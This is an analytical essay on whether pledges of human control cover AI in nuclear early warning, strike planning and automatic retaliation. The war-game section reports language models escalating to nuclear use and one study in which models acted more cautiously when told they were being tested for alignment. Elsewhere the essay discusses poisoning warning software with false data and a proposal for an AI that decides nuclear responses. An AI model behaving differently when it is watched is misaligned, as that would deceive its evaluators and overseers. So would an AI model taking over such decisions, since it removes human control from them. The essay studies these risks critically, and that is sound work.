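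The promise of human control over "actions" means little unless some of the things machines do count as actions. A government could avoid the problem by arguing that sensors do not perform actions, because only people act, but the promise would then guarantee human control only over things that humans already do.

The United States could also argue that the only critical action is the final assessment by the commander of NORAD. This reading is simpler to apply and close to present practice. But the commander's judgement can be no better than the evidence it rests on, and a shared classifier could determine nearly all of that evidence.

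Under a more demanding test, a step would be critical if an error there could reach the president before anyone had a realistic chance to catch it. A single satellite detection would usually not be critical, because radar data and human analysts come afterwards. A program that merged the satellite and radar data and hid the originals would be critical. So would a filter that discarded signals before any person saw them, because nobody would know there was an error to catch.

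On this test, whether a step is critical depends on the rest of the system. If engineers removed the direct sensor displays from a command center, the remaining software would become critical even if its code had not changed. Officials would have to reassess which steps are critical after each upgrade, and outsiders could not check their answer without seeing classified designs. That may be why governments prefer to leave "critical" undefined. The American report of 2026 dropped the word, which avoids the question.

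### The case for AI in warning

The main argument for AI is that it could reduce false alarms. Saltini and colleagues expect it to tell real warheads from decoys and to confirm threats sooner. The need for such help is growing. Hayes reports that staff at the American satellite control base in Colorado see between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, whereas armies in recent wars have sometimes fired hundreds in a day. Falcone and colleagues, who are wary of AI in warning, agree that machine learning would relieve some of the pressure from this volume of data.

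AI might also give leaders more time. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that faster and more accurate information would be especially valuable to the United States, which keeps the option of launching before an attack arrives. A president who received a reliable assessment two minutes sooner could use those minutes to question it, but Amoroso and colleagues warn that checking the AI's output could take up the time saved.

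The public evidence for these benefits is thin. Saltini and colleagues infer much of their forecast from STRATCOM's statements and plans. They cite a study of fault warnings in electricity grids for the claim that AI can merge sensor data more efficiently. That makes the idea plausible, but no warning center has ever seen a nuclear missile attack, so warning centers lack the many real examples that grid operators can learn from.

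The old false alarms give the argument mixed support. A better classifier might have recognized the falling rocket body of October 1979 or the reflected sunlight of 1983. It would not have helped with the failed chip, which corrupted messages after the analysis was finished. It is also unclear whether it would have helped in November 1979, when the system displayed a simulation designed to look like an attack.

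Sankaran doubts that AI would add much speed to a system that is already highly automated, and proposes using it instead to look for evidence that an alarm is false. The algorithm, trained on past false alarms, could present that evidence to leaders who expect the worst. The idea is attractive because it would give officers a reason to hesitate, which they now have to find for themselves. But if the algorithm produced a case against every alarm, it would also produce one against a real alarm. There are also few well-documented alarms to train it on, and the next one may have a cause that none of them had.

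For lack of real examples, engineers would have to train any machine-learning software used in warning largely on simulations, which depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles. Falcone and colleagues warn that a system trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. An adversary could also feed the software false data to hide an attack or invent one.

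A long record of correct answers would not show that warning software is reliable. Attacks are so rare that, under the example's assumptions, a program that reported "no attack" every day would be right on 999,999 days in a million and still be useless. Falcone and colleagues fear that such a record would teach operators to trust the software more than it deserves. They give the example of a fictional sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning and can no longer see the raw data behind it, so cannot check it as the duty officers did in 1980.

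Greater accuracy cannot easily make up for the loss of independence between sensors. If AI cut the shared classifier's false alarms to a tenth, or one day in 100,000, an alarm would be right about 9% of the time, up from 1%. Two independent sensors achieve 99% even at the original error rate. To match them, the classifier could raise a false alarm only once in 100 million days, or about 270,000 years, and no test on real data could show that it met that standard.

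AI could still help if engineers used it to improve each sensor separately and kept the raw data available to the crews. Higgins suggests several algorithms trained on different data, checks against independent sources, and a warning system that can still work when the AI fails. But different training data would not be enough to make the algorithms' errors independent. If the simulations used to train two algorithms relied on the same mistaken intelligence report about a new missile, both could misclassify the missile in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

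## Option generation and advice to the leader

A president who believes a warning usually decides what to do by picking from a short list of strike options, most of which officials wrote months or years earlier. Software that helps write the list can affect the decision even if it isn't used when the president chooses.

### How a target becomes an option

STRATCOM and the regional military commands propose enemy facilities and forces as targets, vet the proposals and choose among them. They can add a target whenever intelligence officers find one or the government changes its aims. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses how each target would respond to explosions of different sizes and stores the result in a database as a "vulnerability number". The Department of Defense acknowledges that the engineering models behind these numbers contain simplifying assumptions.

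Planners next match weapons to targets, a step called weaponeering. They compare a weapon's yield and accuracy with the target's size, strength and defences. They also choose the aim point, where possible one that lets a single weapon damage several targets. Other planners then assign particular missiles and aircraft, with routes and times. Timing matters because one nuclear explosion can disable another weapon arriving nearby. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020), STRATCOM works out nuclear plans down to the individual sortie, meaning one flight by one aircraft.

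Much of the work of preparing strike options is calculation, which suits software. Turning a president's aims into targets takes more interpretation. The Federation of American Scientists describes scores of officials who "translate" presidential guidance into "an array of complex strike options". A STRATCOM unit of 430 people wrote the 2012 war plan, according to the Federation's *US Nuclear War Plan Updated Amidst Nuclear Policy Review*. A new president inherits options that a large staff derived from a predecessor's instructions. The plan dated 1 February 2009, twelve days after Barack Obama took office, rested on guidance that the Bush administration had issued in 2001 and 2002.

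In a crisis, planners can use adaptive planning to add options, for example against mobile missiles that have moved, and they may have longer than the few minutes of a launch under attack. Chambers and colleagues also considered cases in which a president would have hours or days, such as after a limited nuclear strike on an ally.

The list of options that reaches the president is far shorter than the plan behind it. An account of the 1963 version, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), describes pages of dense text with colour cartoons that looked like comic books. Today's briefers would also have to cover the diplomatic, strategic and legal implications of a strike. Someone has to reduce all this to a few sentences, and language models are an obvious candidate for that task.

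### Whether "informing" covers a plan written months earlier

The American, British and French promises of 2022 cover actions critical to "informing" a decision on nuclear use. The crisis briefing plainly informs the president, and so does an option that planners write during the crisis. It is less clear whether a plan that software drafted in peacetime counts as informing the decision.

A government could argue that software drafting a plan in advance does not inform a decision, because informing one means supplying information to somebody who is about to make it. When the plan is drafted, nobody is about to decide, and the plan may never be considered for use. The Pentagon also lists planning and decision-making as separate functions of NC3. But none of the pledges limits its coverage to work done shortly before a decision, and a president with ten minutes to decide depends more on the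 previous year's work than on anything the staff can do during the call. For example, when a briefer says that an option has a 65% chance of destroying its target, the figure comes from the plan.

The broader reading makes more sense. Officials do nearly all the work of nuclear planning in advance, so a pledge that did not apply to such work would cover very little.

This does not mean a person must approve every calculation. For early warning, a sensible test was whether an error could reach the president before anyone had a realistic chance to catch it. Peacetime planning does better on this test because reviewers have months. If software wrote a plan in March, lawyers and targeting officers might have until September to review it. Humans would be in the loop in a useful sense if those reviewers understood the plan and could reject it, but only nominally if they signed it because there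 was too much to read.

The routine step of assigning vulnerability numbers to targets may be the one that most needs a human check. Suppose software does this for a thousand bunkers and rates them all as weaker than they are. Planners calculate damage expectancy by multiplying the probability of arrival by the probability of damage, so 0.81 and 0.8 give 0.65. If the true probability of damage is 0.5, the expectancy is only 0.41. Every option against those bunkers would carry the same error, and nobody at the briefing would be likely to notice it.

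### What "replace" permits

In March 2026, STRATCOM's commander called AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in his Arms Control Association speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). STRATCOM also promised that these tools would not replace human decision-making critical to advising and executing, which presumably means advising the president and carrying out the president's orders.

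The commander's phrase "now integral" describes present use of AI, whereas a year earlier the previous commander had described AI as central to modernizing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which was largely a plan. But the commander said the purpose was to analyse "vast data streams", and STRATCOM has duties besides nuclear planning, so the remark does not establish that software already drafts strike options.

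"Advising" suits this stage better than "informing", the word used in the 2022 pledges, because an adviser compares and recommends options as well as reporting facts. The weakness is in the word "replace", because a machine replaces human decision-making only when it takes over the decision, and it can do a great deal without going that far.

If software drafts an option and a colonel signs it, the colonel has still decided. The same is true if software ranks the options and STRATCOM's commander recommends the top one, although automation bias makes the commander more likely to choose it. The word "decide" sets no minimum for how much of the thinking people must do, so humans still make the decision even if two officers now review a plan that forty once reviewed.

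STRATCOM's promise is harder to apply to the options left out. If an officer used to choose which options to omit and software now does, the software has replaced a human decision, and STRATCOM has broken its promise if that decision was critical to advising the president. But suppose the software generates 10,000 combinations of weapons and targets, which no staff could have written, and discards all but ten. No human ever made those 9,990 decisions, so the software has not replaced anyone. A promise not to "replace" human decisions therefore protects tasks that people perform today but does little to cover new ones that only machines can perform.

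The word is easier to understand than "meaningful human control", and it rules out the worst arrangement, in which software sends the president a recommendation that no officer has considered. U.S. Strategic Command's *Mission Statement* says the command wants emerging technology to "improve human decision-making", though it accepts "informed risk" in doing so. Improvement is the more demanding standard, because a planning tool that left the commander understanding less about the options would fail it even if every officer kept the same job. However, the command states improvement as an aim, not as a limit on what it will do.

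Kimball objects that faster processing may endanger human oversight of decisions and of "the plans that support them". The promise not to replace human decision-making does not address this objection, because people can keep making decisions while losing oversight of the plans.

### A free choice among three options

Suppose an enemy has used one nuclear weapon against an American base abroad, and the president has an hour to respond. Software drafts four options for striking the missile site that launched the weapon. Months earlier, a planning officer set the software to hide any option with a damage expectancy below 0.70. Each weapon again has an arrival probability of 0.81. The figures are invented.

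| Option | Damage probability per weapon | Damage expectancy | Estimated civilian deaths | On the president's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one high-yield weapon | 0.95 | 0.77 | 60,000 | Yes |
| B: two medium-yield weapons | 0.90 | 0.93, if they fail independently | 70,000 | Yes |
| C: one medium-yield weapon | 0.90 | 0.73 | 40,000 | Yes |
| D: one low-yield weapon | 0.80 | 0.65 | 2,000 | No |

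The president hears an accurate briefing on options A, B and C and chooses C because it kills the fewest people. Nobody pressures the president, who could have refused all three. But this president would have preferred D, which the briefing left out, accepting a loss of eight percentage points in damage expectancy to spare 38,000 people.

A human made the decision to use nuclear weapons, which satisfies the Lima sentence on its narrow reading. STRATCOM could also say that software replaced nobody, since an officer set the rule and the commander recommended from the list. The 2022 loop wording is harder to satisfy because no human took part when the software discarded D. That action was critical to informing the decision, since it determined what the president knew and no one was in a position to catch the mistake before the president chose.

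Human staffs have always left options out too. A colonel applying the same rule would have produced the same three options, and few people would say that the president had lost control to the colonel. But the colonel would know about D. If the president asked whether there was anything smaller, the colonel could say yes and explain the rule. When software does the filtering, someone can answer that question only if they have looked at the options it removed.

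The colonel might also have seen that the rule did not fit, because a high damage expectancy matters more when the aim is to destroy missiles before launch than when it is to show resolve and end the war. If the rules are written down, an officer can at least find the 0.70 afterwards. A machine-learning system that had learned planners' past preferences might give D a low score without any written rule for an officer to find.

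In this example, the problem could be fixed by adding a line to the list saying that the software had left out a low-yield option and why. If the software had discarded thousands of options, the list could not explain each one, but it could still show the least destructive and the one that came closest to qualifying. The software should also always list the option of not using nuclear weapons, which Chambers and colleagues point out is open to a president in every case.

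### War games with language models

Since 2024, researchers have tested what language models do when they play leaders or advisers in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) drew the most attention to the subject. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries over 14 days, choosing each country's actions from a list of 27. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting situations, and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

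Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. They lowered its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and the average escalation score fell by 48%. When they instead added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation, the score fell by 57% and the nuclear attacks stopped. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But their result also implies that whoever writes such instructions has considerable influence over the model's advice.

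Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time and could say one thing while doing another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and a rule simulating accidents turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war twice.

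GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This matters for launch under attack, which gives a leader an extremely short deadline. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The largest of these studies found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying which country made the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

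The gap between 95% and 2% arises partly because Payne counted games in which nuclear use happened at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's models also had an opponent, a history of betrayals and a game to win. A model's behaviour in one setting is evidently a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

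One of their checks repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added to the list. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. On arms control, where the only other choices were to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 times they proposed cooperating under conditions, a preference hidden by the original list, which lacked that option.

Wording that has no military significance can affect a model's advice as much as the facts do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an unarmed rival. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up with English prompts, the launch rate was 93% with an instruction to reason in English and 37% with an instruction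 to reason in Japanese. Five other models mostly advised launching regardless of the language. The prompt was deliberately amoral, told the models that their leaders expected to win, and presented the task as a game because some models refused to answer a direct question.

Tests may also make a model look safer than it is in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a full-scale war. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's rating went down. The most important factor for 17 of the 20 models was the chance of success when the sentence was absent, but civilian casualties became the most important for 12 when it was added. A military that checked a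 planning tool with an obvious safety test could therefore see more cautious behaviour than its officers would get in use.

None of these experiments tested a nuclear command system. The researchers gave general-purpose models invented or simplified situations and mostly asked them to pick from a list of options. A planning staff would more likely ask a model to write the list using classified data, with officers reviewing its work and able to reject it. None of the experiments measured whether leaders chose differently when a model, rather than a person, had drafted their options. Most also did not compare models with humans. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did, giving models the same briefings and options as human players, but it used general training simulations, not nuclear command.

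The sensitivity carries over to advice for a president, but the percentages don't predict what that advice would be. A model's advice can change with the language it reasons in, a deadline, an added sentence or chance, and a president looking at three finished options would see none of these influences. If the promise of human control over "informing" covers options written by software, it ought to cover the instructions and settings that shape them.

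### More options, faster revision and more time

The case for using software to help generate options is that planners write most of them for imagined crises, and a real crisis may not resemble any that they imagined. Software could search far more combinations of targets and weapons, including strikes with smaller or non-nuclear weapons. Chambers and colleagues recommended developing more non-nuclear options so that a president would feel less pressure to use nuclear weapons.

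Research on conventional warfare suggests the speed is achievable. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) reports that software could generate and evaluate alternatives during a simulated ground battle. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) points to the potential of language models to draft such plans quickly. Probability estimates are a weaker point. Planners can calculate damage to a bunker from physics and test data, but Probasco and colleagues note that few military models of the less physical kind have been adequately validated. A software estimate that an option had a 70% chance of ending the war would therefore be much less reliable than a damage estimate presented in the same format.

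Generating more options does not necessarily give a president more choice. A president who can absorb only three will see three, whether staff wrote five or software wrote five thousand, but how those three are selected matters far more when there are five thousand. The mechanized-combat study suggests presenting results as the search finds them when time is short. A commander who stopped such a search after two minutes would miss anything it would have found in the third, even though no one had decided to leave it out. The study lists how best to group results for the decision-maker as an open question.

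Human review limits how much time software can save in revising options. Suppose a new option takes four hours to calculate and draft, and two more for lawyers and senior staff to review. Software that did the calculation and drafting in six minutes would cut the total from six hours to just over two, a significant gain in a crisis lasting a day. But review would then take up about 95% of the time, and commanders in a hurry would be tempted to shorten it.

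Whether leaders would get more time to think also depends on the enemy. In August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, STRATCOM's commander, argued that the United States must adopt AI for what GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* called "decision and warfighting advantage". That month Breaking Defense also reported his warning that adversaries could use AI in targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines". Russian or Chinese officials could say the same about American planning software. If both sides learn to revise their strike plans in minutes, a president may save an hour of planning but face an opponent who can strike an hour sooner.

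## Pre-delegated authority and automatic retaliation

A leader can decide how to respond to a nuclear attack years before one happens. Under pre-delegation, the leader authorizes subordinates to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, and the subordinates judge whether those circumstances have arisen. A conditional order gives them less discretion because it also specifies what they, or a machine, must do. Governments have used or considered both arrangements because they feared that an enemy would kill the leader or cut communications before the leader could order a response.

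Most pledges of human control do not specify which human must decide, and none specifies when. A general who acts on an old authorization signed by a president could therefore be consistent with these pledges, since both the general and the president are human.

### American instructions, 1956 to 1968

American presidents had sole authority to use nuclear weapons, but they also delegated it in advance. Under the 1956 policy, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, the president would authorize any use of nuclear weapons and determine any authorization "given in advance". *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* dates one such authorization, for defence against air attack over the United States and its coastal zones, to April 1956. President Eisenhower signed a broader authorization in May 1957. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented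 Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved instructions for commanders in late 1959.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the Strategic Air Command version of the instructions. Certain commanders could use nuclear weapons when the urgency of events "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President" or a stand-in. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States required the president's order unless he and the Pentagon could not communicate. Even then, the instructions required proof, by procedures the president had approved, that an attack had occurred. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor. An early draft, The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also limited commanders to the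 necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use immediately.

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower himself tightened the wording of successive drafts and objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly declassified documents from the Eisenhower and Johnson*, he did not want them to pass the authority further down without his specific approval. But the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-bloc troops had overrun those forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear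 war.

President Johnson approved updated instructions for pre-delegated nuclear use in March 1964, four months after he took office. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described them that September in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). They covered four emergencies. In an air or space attack on the United States or an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could fire at military targets in the air or at sea without contacting the president if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack. In a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad, they had to make every effort to reach him first. Bundy traced this distinction to Eisenhower's belief that a nuclear weapon that hit only military forces was a much less serious matter.

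By October 1968 these orders, code-named "Furtherance", worried Johnson's advisers. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford said the orders called for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president was dead or missing when an attack came. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, adds that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country had launched it. Clifford recommended retaliating against only one country, with a limited response as an option, and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, supported the change and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the new ones the next day. Bundy's summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union as a target,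 so either the orders had changed since 1964 or he had left China out.

The papers implementing the 1968 version provided for a commander's "personal authority" to pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable, which Eisenhower had been reluctant to allow. It is unclear whether President Nixon kept Johnson's orders. Burr wrote in 2012 that there was still no public record of whether pre-delegation survived in some form or plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it. A Pentagon representative apparently opposed full disclosure in the 2001 release because some of the text related to war plans then in effect. This hints that pre-delegation survived, but the withheld text might concern targets or procedures rather than delegation.

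### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captain of each of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government, and one of the tests is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office, so their possible contents are known only from former officials and historians such as Peter Hennessy. They usually list four options: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command.

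A prime minister who writes "retaliate" has made a conditional decision, and the captain decides only whether the condition is met. One who writes "use your own judgement" has left the decision to the captain. If Britain's "political control" means that only the prime minister can authorize use, the first letter fits that definition fairly well. The second fits only if permission to decide counts as authorization, in which case political control could consist of a politician's choice to let a naval officer decide.

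The letters do have one advantage over the American orders of the 1960s, because a British captain should always have the current prime minister's letter. Johnson governed for four months under another president's arrangements before he approved instructions that he understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, which President Kennedy had also kept.

### The Soviet and Russian Perimeter system

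According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Russia's Perimeter system uses rockets to broadcast launch orders directly to missile silos if an attack has destroyed the ordinary communication lines. This is the best-documented part of Perimeter. Journalists often call the system the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that would launch Russia's missiles by itself if the country's leaders were dead.

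*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a Soviet procedure in which the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. After a warning, the leaders could confer by secure link and send a "preliminary command", which made launch possible but did not order it. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to give the launch order itself if it had confirmed the explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

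The dispute is whether people at the reserve post had to make that last choice. In 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers that they did not. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) quotes his description of a system, already in place, that would detect an attack by its light, radioactivity and blast pressure, then fire the command rockets with "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he replied that it was switched off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

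Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted him the following year. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and it "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, who later said the system existed.

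A Soviet document supports Surikov's account. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He is unlikely to have written this if the system was already running. Belyakov suggested activating it in a crisis and notifying the adversary. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support and that the Soviet system never operated fully automatically.

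Other writers still describe an automatic system. RAND defines the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers underground and sensors that automatically recognize an attack. The two accounts may be closer to Podvig's than they appear, since sensors could detect the explosions automatically while officers still decided whether to send the order. On the available evidence, the fully automatic version was probably designed but never put into service. That conclusion is weaker for Russia today, because the blog Russian Defense Policy relayed a report by the news agency Interfax that Perimeter had been modernized, and Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the crew of the reserve post would have.

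Even in the staffed version, a few officers could end up deciding whether to start the retaliation. Podvig thinks the threshold for giving the preliminary command is "not prohibitively high", because it is not a launch order. A leader might send it as a precaution, expecting to make the real decision later, and be killed before doing so. Russia pledged in 2026 that its top leaders would keep "strict control", but in this case they would only have made the launch possible.

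The arrangement also has a safety advantage, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. In Podvig's account, Soviet planners could wait for explosions before retaliating because they expected enough missiles to survive.

### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, contains the plainest official promise of automatic retaliation. According to state media quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command and control system "in danger". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and interprets the clause as an attempt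 to deter South Korea and the United States from killing Kim Jong Un.

The same law gives Kim "all decisive powers" over the weapons, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. It also sets up a command body to help him, though APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* expects this body's role to be nominal. Kim's sole authority is consistent with an automatic strike if the strike is his own decision, made in advance and carried out without him. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes the law's command provisions as balancing deterrence against a highly personal system of rule. A dictator who trusts nobody else with the weapons has no deputy to retaliate on his behalf, and a rule requiring automatic retaliation is one way to make up for that.

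"Automatically" may not refer to a machine. It might mean only that officers must launch without waiting for another order. North Korea also has good reason to be vague, because the threat deters best if its enemies believe nobody could stop the strike. Belyakov wanted the same effect when he proposed notifying the adversary.

The condition for retaliation is more troubling than the word "automatically". Officers at the Soviet reserve post had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the leadership was gone. The North Korean law requires only that an attack has put the command system in danger, which a conventional strike on a headquarters could do while Kim was alive and able to decide. Another provision permits nuclear use when an attack on the nuclear command is imminent, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. Someone would have to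 judge what counts as danger during a war, possibly with communications down. Analysts quoted by the Lincoln Daily News feared that a catastrophic miscalculation would become more likely if Kim delegated the launch to lower commanders in a crisis.

North Korea has since codified its nuclear command-and-control protocols in a revised constitution, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the text published in November strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. Greater dependence on Kim increases the need for some provision for his death.

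### Proposals for an American system

In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand". They thought faster and stealthier Russian and Chinese missiles would soon leave a president too little time to respond. Of the remedies they considered, they favoured an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and promoted nearly every other use of AI, publicly rejected the idea within weeks. Lowther and McGiffin renewed their proposal in 2024, after members of Congress had introduced a bill to block launches by autonomous systems.

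The proposal does not make clear how much the software would decide. If the president had chosen a response for every kind of attack, the software would only recognize the attack and look up the response. But "decides" could also mean that the software chooses among responses or judges how to classify an unforeseen attack. A president cannot write a rule for every possible attack, so the software would probably have to make some of these judgements even if its designers did not intend it to.

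Unlike the Soviet post, which waited for explosions, the American system would act on warning. It is useful because it would respond before the incoming missiles arrive, so it would have to rely on the sensors at the stage when false alarms occur.

Korobushin believed that the Americans already had something similar. He told his interviewers that American airborne command posts used "the recorded voice of the president" to activate launch commands. Whether or not he was right, a recording illustrates a conditional order well, since the person who recorded it may be dead by the time it is used.

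### Whether a conditional order is a human decision

One argument for treating an order written in advance as a human decision compares it to a patient's written refusal of a treatment, made in case of later unconsciousness. The doctors carry out the refusal, but the decision is the patient's. By the same reasoning, a prime minister who writes "retaliate" has decided to retaliate.

There is always some delay between a nuclear order and its effect. A president who orders a strike and dies a minute later has still made the decision, even though submarine crews may need about 15 minutes to launch. It is hard to say when the delay becomes too long for the decision to count as the president's. A defender of pre-delegation could add that an order written over several quiet weeks may be wiser than one given in six minutes by telephone, and that American policy in 1956 already treated advance authorization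 as the president's own.

The objection is that a person who gives a conditional order approves a response to a type of event without knowing who will attack, how heavily, whether by mistake, or what will be left to save. Three presidents had approved instructions of this kind, and Eisenhower had edited his carefully. Yet by 1968 the "Furtherance" instructions called for a full nuclear strike on China in response to an attack that China might have had nothing to do with. It is hard to believe that Johnson would have given that order if he had been alive and known the facts.

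Both sides are partly right, and the disagreement narrows once someone other than the author can judge the facts. The patient's doctors can notice that the illness is not the one the document describes. A submarine captain who hears that the explosions were an accident can hold back, if the letter leaves room for it. A conditional order is dangerous when nobody makes that second judgement, either because the sensors are wired to the rockets or because officers are trained to obey without asking. A conditional order is therefore a human decision to set a policy for nuclear use. Using the weapons in a particular case is a human decision only if a person also judges that the policy was meant for that case.

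Governments have not accepted this distinction, and their pledges do not oblige them to. A state that built a fully automatic system could say that its leader made the decision when he or she switched it on.

### The three wordings applied

The table applies the wordings to every arrangement, including those of governments that never accepted them.

| Arrangement | Loop wording | Control-and-involvement wording | Decision wording |
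|---|---|---|---|
| American instructions, 1959–1968 | Met for execution, if the commander is carrying out a presidential decision | Met, though control is weak if the orders leave no choice | Met; the commander decides, or the president did earlier |
| British letter ordering retaliation | Met; captain and crew must act | Met | Met by the prime minister's earlier decision |
| British letter leaving the choice to the captain | Met only if the captain may stand in for the leader | Met, if the captain may decide for the state | Met by the captain |
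| Perimeter with a crew that decides | Met in the same way | Met, though the crew may know little beyond the sensor data | Met by the crew |
| Perimeter with an automatic trigger | Not met | Not met; no one takes part at the time | Met only if switching it on counts |
| North Korea's law | Met only if people launch the strike | Met only if people take part in assessing and launching | Met by people at launch, or if the plan itself counts |
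| Automated American response | Not met | Not met | Met only if the president fixed each response in advance |

The first two wordings rule out a machine that retaliates on its own, because they require human involvement in the actions that carry out a decision. A government could argue that the decision wording, which China and the United States affirmed in Lima, allows such a machine. The argument is fairly good on the narrow reading, which covers only the order itself. Even the wide reading adds only the steps before the order, and a leader who sets up the machine in peacetime may take all of those steps with great care.

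None of the wordings clearly rules out pre-delegation to people. The loop wording comes closest because it refers to "decisions by the President". The instructions to Strategic Air Command were written for cases with no time for "a specific decision by the President", which suggests that a commander who fires under advance authority is not carrying out a presidential decision. But the 1956 policy supports the opposite reading, in which the president's advance authorization is the decision and the commander executes it.

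The pledge's wording does not ban pre-delegation, whether the commander is executing the president's decision or making a separate one. In the first case, a human is in the loop and the United States has kept its word. In the second, the pledge does not apply, because it covers only the president's decisions. This second reading would conflict with the doctrine of sole authority, but that is a different commitment. Under the same reading, the promise of a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president would not cover the information that reaches a general who decides in the president's place.

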